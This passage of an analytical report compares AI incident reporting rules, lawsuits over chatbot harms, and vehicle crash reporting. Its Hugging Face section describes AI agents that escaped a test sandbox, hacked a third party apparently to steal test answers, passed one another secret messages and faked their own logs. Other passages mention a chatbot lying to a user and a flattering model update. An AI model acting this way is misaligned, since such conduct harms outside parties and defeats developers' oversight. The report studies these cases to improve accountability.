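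Records of McGee's earlier driving may be as important as the video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. In the terms used for chatbots, the danger was *unanswered*, because the monitoring detected his inattention but he could easily get around its response.

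### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know about the fight over the data.

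Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is also investigating OpenAI over the FSU shooting, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

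Other plaintiffs have settled. In September 2026 Tesla reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver. Tesla usually settles shortly before trial, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), which describes *Benavides* as the exception.

### What each system found first

| | Reports under the order | *Benavides v. Tesla* |
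|---|---|---|
| Events | 3,763 Tesla crashes by July 2026 | One crash |
| Speed | Five days to reach NHTSA once Tesla knows | Five and a half years to recover the snapshot |
| Public detail | Car model, month, road, object struck | Distances, alerts, the driver's history, staff testimony |
| Independent checking | None before publication, though NHTSA can investigate | Opposing experts, cross-examination and a judge |
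| Main gaps | Mileage, redacted causes, crashes Tesla never hears about | No similar crashes for comparison, and secrecy if the parties settle |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, identified Autopilot's central weakness before either source did, after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. It recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and check more effectively that drivers are paying attention. Tesla did not respond. Both recommendations apply closely to the Key Largo crash.

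NHTSA later reached a similar conclusion about drivers' attention, and Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. Mary Cummings, an expert for the *Benavides* plaintiffs, thought the changes would "probably" have prevented McGee's crash by suspending his access to Autopilot. NHTSA then counted 20 crashes in recalled cars and opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate, a test that a lawsuit over one crash can't provide.

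The plaintiffs used the agencies' findings as evidence, but there is little sign that the agencies used information from the lawsuits. The hacker recovered the snapshot ten months after the recall, so the snapshot cannot have prompted the recall, and no public document appears to show NHTSA using it since. The agency could still use it, because much of the evidence came out at trial.

Most of what the lawsuit found first concerned Tesla itself. It showed that the company could lose a crash file and then tell a court it had never received it. A Tesla engineer also conceded at trial that the company had kept no records of Autopilot crashes until March 2018, about three years after launch, according to Particle.news' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*. NHTSA's crash form has no field that would have revealed either fact.

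The agencies' advantage is that they can investigate quickly and without taking a side. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA announced an investigation three days later, one of nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes it has opened since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Early reports said the car was using driver assistance. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. Such a crash still counts under the order if Autopilot was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so the totals don't measure how often the software was at fault.

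### The switch that General Motors changed

In an older case, a lawsuit exposed a defect that a regulator had already looked for. Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power on the road. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, brought in an engineer, Mark Hood, who compared the ignition switch from her car with a new replacement. The new switch had a longer plunger, so the key took more force to turn. With the older switch, a knock or a heavy key ring could turn off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags might then fail to deploy. General Motors (GM) had changed the part without changing its part number.

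NHTSA had considered investigating airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times because it saw no clear trend compared with similar models. Under a law passed in 2000, carmakers were already sending it regular counts of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. But the counts used broad categories, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that companies had considerable freedom in choosing among them. The same failing switch could appear as an engine problem in one report and an airbag problem in another.

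NHTSA also received a 2007 report in which a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch's position to the airbags' failure in a fatal Cobalt crash, but its staff did not understand how the two were connected. More reports of the same kind would not have solved that problem, because someone had to take the part out of a car and work out how it failed.

GM's investigators had been puzzled for years because newer cars rarely had the problem and the parts records showed no change, until Hood's comparison explained the difference. This is a good reason to record exact versions in any incident report. Tesla gives NHTSA its software version but keeps it from the public, so outside engineers can't check whether crashes rose or fell after an update. For chatbots, the model name is not enough to identify the version, since GPT-4o kept its name when an April 2025 update made it overly flattering.

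Other drivers still waited a long time to learn what the lawsuit had uncovered. In April 2013, GM's switch engineer told Cooper under oath that he knew of no change to the switch, but a document released the next year showed that he had approved the change in 2006. GM settled confidentially with the Meltons in September 2013 and began its recall in February 2014, ten months after the engineer's testimony. Cooper then wrote to NHTSA that GM's account of what it had known was incomplete. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and a GM compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

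## What the reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union would have caught

NHTSA's crash order requires a report when a single person dies in a crash with driving software on. The reporting duties in the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union are harder to trigger. Some apply only to certain uses of AI, and others only to harm far greater than any alleged in the chatbot lawsuits.

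### What each rule requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
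- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

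New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours also start as soon as a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

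The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems and covers any incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, among other things. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

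California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and report once a year how often they referred users to crisis services.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
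|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | New York's Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
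| Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure | The national regulator where the incident happened | No duty to publish | Set by member states, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by providers |
| Article 55 and the code | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 10 for a death and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
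| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly, from July 2027 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | The reported data, on the office's website | No fine, but injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The California and New York fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars private citizens from suing over violations.

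The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the duty in Article 55, which began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI in August 2026.

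None of these rules requires a public summary before 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how well they work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The chatbot cases under each rule

The table below treats each rule as if it had been in force at the time, had covered OpenAI's model, and had applied where the deaths happened. These assumptions are generous, because all three cases took place outside the EU and third-party estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4o below California's threshold.

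| Case | SB 53 and RAISE | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's suicide | No | Probably not, because a general chatbot is not high-risk | Probably, within 10 days of OpenAI learning that ChatGPT was involved | Only in a yearly count of crisis referrals |
| Tumbler Ridge, when OpenAI banned the account | No | No | No, because nobody had yet been hurt | No |
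| Tumbler Ridge, after the shooting | No | Probably not | Arguably, if ChatGPT contributed | No |
| Killing of Suzanne Adams | No | Probably not | Arguably, if ChatGPT contributed | Only if ChatGPT referred her son to a crisis service |

The code of practice performs best because it sets a low threshold for harm and covers a broad range of models. But its reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI may well have first heard of Adam Raine from his parents' lawsuit, filed on 26 August 2025. If so, the lawsuit would have prompted the report, which would have been due on 5 September.

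The code also requires a causal link, or at least a reasonable suspicion of one. OpenAI told a court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. A company preparing that defence would be reluctant to tell a regulator that it suspected otherwise, and its lawyers would probably read the report before anyone sent it. The crash order avoids this problem because a carmaker has to report that its software was on, whether or not the software was to blame.

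None of the rules would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter when it banned her account in June 2025. California and New York both require companies to report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours, but only if it already counts as a critical safety incident. A user's plan to commit a shooting does not count as one, however soon she means to act.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, if they tell the authorities about a violation of the act or a substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The OpenAI reviewers who wanted to call the police could not have relied on either ground, though other California laws might have helped them.

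SB 243 addresses suicide, and ChatGPT would probably count as a companion chatbot because it remembers past conversations and many people use it for company. But the law does not require a report when a user dies. If OpenAI's count is right, Adam's conversations would have added something like a hundred referrals to a statewide total, which would not show that they all went to one boy or that he had died. The total also omits the worst failures, in which a chatbot never detects that a user is suicidal and so makes no referrals. A rising total could therefore mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting them.

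The law may produce more information through the courts, because people injured by a violation can sue and could seek the records behind the yearly total.

### Why eight deaths do not count as a catastrophe

The simplest reason is that the eight deaths and about two dozen injuries at Tumbler Ridge fall well short of the "more than 50" that SB 53 requires.

A lower death threshold would not have been enough, though. If a gunman used a chatbot to plan an attack that killed 100 people, the attack would still fall outside the definition. The chatbot would have helped with guns, not with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A human being would have committed the murders, and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. To cover smaller attacks of this kind, legislators would have to change both the death threshold and the list of things the model must have done.

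The category for loss of control probably wouldn't cover a case like *Raine*, even though it has no minimum number of victims. The act doesn't define the phrase, but lists it beside stolen weights and models that deceive their developers, and a chatbot that gives a user a terrible answer is still running where its developer put it. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control to the extent that it breaks its developer's rules, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can weaken in long conversations. The deception category wouldn't cover ChatGPT's false claim to Allan Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI, because the claim deceived a user and the category is about models that deceive their developer.

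The legislature had reasons for setting the reporting threshold so high. In its findings, it wrote of alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, incident reports are meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The office that receives them also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, and would have little idea how to handle a report about one teenager's chats.

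A law that required a report whenever a user died by suicide would also be unworkable. About nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and OpenAI would hear of very few of these deaths. A workable law would require a report only when there was some sign of a connection, such as a credible claim by a relative, a doctor or the police that the chatbot had played a part.

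The high threshold has a serious drawback even for catastrophes. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that if only mass deaths or enormous damage trigger a report, the government will mostly learn what it already knows. They argue for broader criteria, especially since a report takes so little work. They would make an event reportable if it is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety measures.

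Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a report after a single death, even if the AI led to it only indirectly, but it covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for. The act lists uses such as hiring staff, marking exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits, along with AI in products such as medical devices. A language model sold for marking essays is therefore high-risk, but a general chatbot that a pupil uses for help with an essay, and later tells that he wants to die, probably is not. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could count as a medical device, but OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as one.

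Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They also found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. (Illinois has since adopted the same definition as the other two states.)

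### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was much closer to what legislators had in mind. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using a released model and a more powerful unreleased one. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

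Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was and had told the police. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the breach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that, according to the company, its security team noticed the unusual activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI learned of the breach only when it read Hugging Face's announcement. The difference would matter under any law whose reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident.

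California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena went through that category element by element in July. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exemption for tests posed little obstacle, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish was a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion with limited financial harm was far from mass injury, and concluded that the incident was arguably not reportable.

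The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, after Snow had spoken. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. Falsifying logs clearly subverts a developer's monitoring. Whether it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can judge that it does not.

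This is a strange test to apply before a first report. Arnold and Llerena observe that people often need an incident's details to decide whether it was deceptive or dangerous, and the report is supposed to provide those details.

California might also have learned something from the risk summaries that SB 53 requires. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Such a summary could mention an escape that was not a critical safety incident. But the act sets no minimum for what an assessment must examine, and Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty can give companies a reason to assess less.

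The EU code of practice probably fits the incident best, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model causes and allows five days to report them. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 16 July, its public statement on 21 July came on the last day allowed for a report. The public has no right to know whether OpenAI also sent a report to the AI Office.

### Would a lawsuit have revealed it?

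A lawsuit would almost certainly not have revealed OpenAI's role as quickly as the company's own admission did, and might never have revealed it. Hugging Face knew it had been hacked but not by whom. It could have sued an unnamed defendant and demanded records from internet companies to trace the attack, but it had already stopped the intrusion and the police could do the tracing. After OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", which suggests he was unlikely to sue. The incident also lacked the injured person and large damages that usually attract a lawyer.

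The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company was under pressure to do so. Hugging Face had published its account, the police had received a complaint, and an investigator might soon have traced the agents to OpenAI. The company would have faced much less pressure if no victim had noticed the escape. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, which also fell outside SB 53.

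Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, citing the company's own admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report. These suits could still add a great deal, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. A state that reaches discovery is not bound by that agreement and can ask what OpenAI knew in May, who knew it, and why the tests continued. California's attorney general has opened an investigation and could ask the same questions sooner.

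The best source for the first facts was a company that had caught an intruder, and a lawsuit that relies on those facts may be the best way to get the missing ones. SB 53 supplied none of these facts. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California may broaden its reporting law. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. The governor's announcement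 cites models that escaped from tests and AI that designs its own successors as reasons for the changes. Legislators could adopt every recommendation aimed at those dangers without requiring anyone to report a suicide linked to AI.

### Confidential reports and public court files

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that releasing a report might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. For instance, a description of how an agent broke out of a test could help someone repeat the attack before other companies had fixed the same vulnerability.

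Companies may also be more candid if their reports are confidential. If a company expects its report to become public, its press office and lawyers will want to write it. A safety engineer who expects only a few officials to read the report can more easily admit, for example, that nobody checked the logs for six weeks.

The state laws protect candour in incident reports less than they seem to. Their exemption from public records law stops a journalist from getting a report from a government office, but it does not obviously stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in discovery. Neither act creates a privilege like the one that covers hospitals' analyses of medical errors. A careful lawyer would therefore advise engineers to write as if a jury might read the report, and companies could end up writing guarded reports that the public still can't see.

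Confidentiality also hides patterns. Suppose five companies each have one similar escape in a year. The state office sees all five, but each company knows only about its own and may put it down to bad luck. The public learns only that there were five incidents of some kind, because the office has to remove names and trade secrets from its yearly summary. If one of the five leads to a lawsuit, outsiders can study that escape in detail, but they still can't learn what happened in the other four.

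There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful may identify the company. The office could reduce this risk by describing the technical cause and leaving out who was involved.

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for more openness. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. A confidential report to California's government would probably not have prompted those disclosures. Public discussion also drew in outside experts, and Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

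Officials can share reports, but not always easily. California lets its emergency office and attorney general pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena criticise some states' limits on sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, because the federal government is best placed to act on a threat to national security. In Europe, reports under Article 73 go to national authorities and those under Article 55 go to the AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine them. If a general-purpose model caused the same failure in a hiring tool and a chatbot, each regulator might see only part of the evidence.

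California and New York also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. This could bring in facts that a company doesn't have or would prefer to leave out, and it costs much less than a lawsuit. But public reports face the same high threshold as developers' reports, and the state offices that receive them "may" review them, whereas they must review those from developers. If the Raines had sent their son's chats to California's office, it would not have been required to read them.

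### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

American officials can also demand information without waiting for an incident. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies had to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, make money from their attention, approve chatbot characters, warn parents and use what people tell the chatbots.

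The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A company can't avoid answering by settling or by persuading a judge that it owed the victim no duty. Unlike a plaintiff with one defendant, the FTC can also ask seven companies the same question, such as what share of alerts about suicidal teenagers a human reads, and compare their answers.

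But the FTC's orders are a one-time request for information, not a reporting system. They concentrate on young users and would not have covered Stein-Erik Soelberg or the adults in other delusion cases. The companies' answers are largely confidential, and the FTC normally publishes only a combined account, which can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. It does not appear to have published findings on chatbots yet. *Raine* began two weeks before the FTC sent the chatbot orders, and the public has learned far more from the lawsuit.

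### What a report must contain

The authorities might not learn much even from a reportable incident. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. A company could meet these requirements for the Hugging Face incident in one paragraph.

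*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what an investigator would need to find the cause of an AI agent incident. It borrows from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the AI, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

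Suppose an agent sends a user's private files to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The page is a contextual factor, and one remedy is to block it. Weak filtering of what the agent reads is a system factor, which the developer has to fix. Treating the page's text as the user's wishes is a cognitive error, which more training might reduce. A short description of the leak would not show which remedy would work best.

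Ezell and colleagues recommend three kinds of information for telling these causes apart. Activity logs record what the agent received, did and, where available, wrote in its reasoning. System documentation and access to the system let investigators see how the developer built it and test whether it fails again. Information about tools shows which ones the agent could use, such as a browser or a bank account, and whether they worked. Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in its report from what it should keep and show to investigators on request.

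That distinction would help in chatbot cases. A first report on Adam Raine could have given the model version, the dates, the number of alerts and what followed each one, without sending seven months of a teenager's private conversations to a government office. OpenAI would have had to preserve the conversations in case an investigator needed them. The EU code similarly calls for a short initial report, then updates and a fuller account of the causes, so the company doesn't have to explain everything while it is still trying to stop the harm.

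Chat logs don't always show why a model behaved as it did. After GPT-4o's April 2025 update, for example, the chats showed the model's flattery but not its cause. OpenAI suspected that several changes to the model's training, each apparently beneficial, had together caused it. Anyone investigating the delusion cases from that spring would need the training records as well as the conversations.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with their own logs, which exposed another weakness. A log is only good evidence if the agent can't edit it, so the developer has to record the activity somewhere the agent can't reach. An investigator should also look for other evidence that could confirm the log. In this case Hugging Face, the victim, had its own logs, which could show what the agents did on its servers even if OpenAI's did not.

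Ezell and colleagues concentrate on why an AI agent failed, and their three groups cover little of why a company's staff failed to respond. The aviation scheme they cite covers this with separate levels for poor supervision and the organisation's own practices. A report on Tumbler Ridge would need both levels, because the chat log and the classifier's scores can't show who decided against calling the police, or why. Arnold and Llerena's list of questions about Hugging Face covers more of the company's response. They ask how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether similar incidents should have warned it, and how soon it told the people affected, none of which California's form requires.

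## What court records can and cannot show as safety data

An investigator with good logs can explain a single failure, but researchers need many cases recorded in the same way to learn which failures are most common or whether chatbots are becoming safer. No regulator publishes such a collection for AI yet, so researchers have turned to court records and news reports, which are far more likely to include some harms than others.

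### 559 federal opinions

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined how AI appears in US federal court opinions, in which judges explain their rulings. Their team searched GovInfo, the US government's public archive, for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages. After the last search, on 25 April 2026, they had 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute.

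The team developed its categories by reading opinions ten at a time and revising the definitions after each batch. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the remaining opinions. Two people checked 50 of its labels, and agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share without legal proceedings (342) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | – |
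| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Most of the 217 opinions in the largest group concern people who used AI to write their court papers, so they reveal little about harm outside the courtroom. Only 38 opinions concern harmful conduct. A random check of 50 labels would include three or four of these, too few to test how well the model recognised them.

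The paper's percentages need care because they use different denominators. The text gives harmful conduct as 6.8% of 559 opinions, while the main table gives 8.1% of 469. The text counts 217 opinions on legal proceedings, but the table's percentage implies 127. The other six topics total 342, and adding 217 gives 559, so the table probably contains an outdated or mistyped figure. The paper's breakdowns by litigant and technology exclude legal proceedings and use 342 as the denominator.

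Even the 38 opinions are a mixed group. In one case, plaintiffs blamed a railway for relying on automated track inspections. In another, a company complained that a client had used its AI service without paying. Passengers' lawsuits against Uber over sexual assaults are more like the chatbot cases. Yu and Hutson describe a claim that Uber's model rated a ride as high-risk but the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, a failure that would count as *unanswered* in a chatbot case.

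The study omits complaints and discovery material. Judges write opinions only when they have something to decide, so a suit that settles early may produce none, while a long one can produce several. The study also omits state courts, which matters a great deal for chatbots. Of the 13 complaints against OpenAI that Bernard and Hendrix list from 13 and 14 October 2026, 12 are in state courts. The other is a proposed class action about children's data.

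### Where lawsuits and recorded incidents differ

Yu and Hutson compared their set of court opinions with a March 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, whose editors catalogue AI failures mainly from news reports. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.9% of the incidents but only 4.7% of the opinions, using the table's denominator. Intellectual property made up 28.8% of the opinions, while the closest matching category in the database had two incidents, or 0.2%. About a quarter of the incidents fell under AI safety failures and limitations, a category with no clear legal counterpart.

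Part of the mismatch arises because an incident database sorts events by what went wrong, while a court sorts them by which law the defendant may have broken. A fake sexual image is one incident, but the victim might sue over privacy, emotional distress and deceptive business practices. One person matched the two sets of categories, and someone else might have matched them differently.

Legal rules also keep courts from examining some harms. Victims of a biased algorithm may have to prove that someone intended to discriminate, which is hard when the bias is hidden in a model. Arbitration clauses can keep a dispute out of court. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court used it to end a suit over terrorist content that Facebook's algorithm had recommended, without deciding whether the algorithm had done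 any harm. Near misses rarely lead to lawsuits because negligence law normally requires an injury.

Someone setting safety priorities from court opinions would pay far more attention to copyright than someone using news reports. The comparison can't show which source is closer to the truth, since journalists also choose what to cover.

In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) collected 12 health care entries from American litigation trackers and added 19 reported harms from a public database, because serious harms may never reach a court. Eleven of the 12 legal entries involved tools that affected treatment decisions, mostly tools that insurers or state agencies used to deny or cut care. None of the 12 involved diagnosis, but four of the 19 reported harms did. Tools that worked badly for doctors were often withdrawn after the doctors complained.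 Patients who lost coverage had no such influence and had to sue, so the court record contains the failures that nobody fixed without a lawsuit.

### How many chatbot suits there are

On 7 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. Plaintiffs had filed seven of the 13 suits the day before.

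Bond reported that by early September 2026, NPR had found more than 30 suits over suicides, shootings and other mental or physical harm involving chatbot users. The total rises to more than 70 with the 30 Tumbler Ridge complaints filed on 2 September, British Columbia's suit, and the four private injury suits and eight state suits filed in October. This excludes any other suits filed after NPR's review.

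There are far fewer events than suits. At least 37 of the suits, about half, concern the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, so counting suits could make mass shootings look like the main danger of chatbots. Counting each event once and leaving out the broad suits by governments leaves about thirty events.

These are also counts of allegations. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets and attorneys general's websites. Four families' suits against Character.AI, including Megan Garcia's, ended for good that month without a ruling on who was at fault. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so the number of new suits against Character.AI may fall for a reason unrelated to the safety of its app.

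### The chance that a harm becomes visible

A harm has to pass several steps before the public can read about it in a court file:

P(visible) = P(recognised) × P(log survives) × P(lawyer accepts) × P(suit filed) × P(record public)

Each probability applies only to harms that have passed the earlier steps. The formula is simplified, since some families sue without a log, but it shows how modest differences at each step multiply.

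Suppose a chatbot fails in two ways, 1,000 times each. In the first kind of failure, it encourages a suicidal user, who then dies. In the second, it gives medical advice that leads someone to delay treatment for a serious illness. The percentages below are invented.

| Step | Suicide | Delayed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone connects the harm with the chatbot | 50% | 5% |
| The log survives | 50% | 25% |
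| A lawyer accepts the case | 10% | 5% |
| The client goes on to sue | 80% | 80% |
| The complaint becomes public | 100% | 100% |
| **Chance of becoming visible** | **2%** | **0.05%** |
| **Expected suits from 1,000 cases** | **20** | **0.5** |

The two harms are equally common, but the expected ratio of suits is 40 to 1. Most of the gap comes from the first step, connecting the harm to a chatbot. A parent who opens a dead teenager's phone may find the conversations at once, but a cancer patient who waited six months may never think to blame a chatbot. There is also a 61% chance that the medical failure produces no suit and so never appears in court records.

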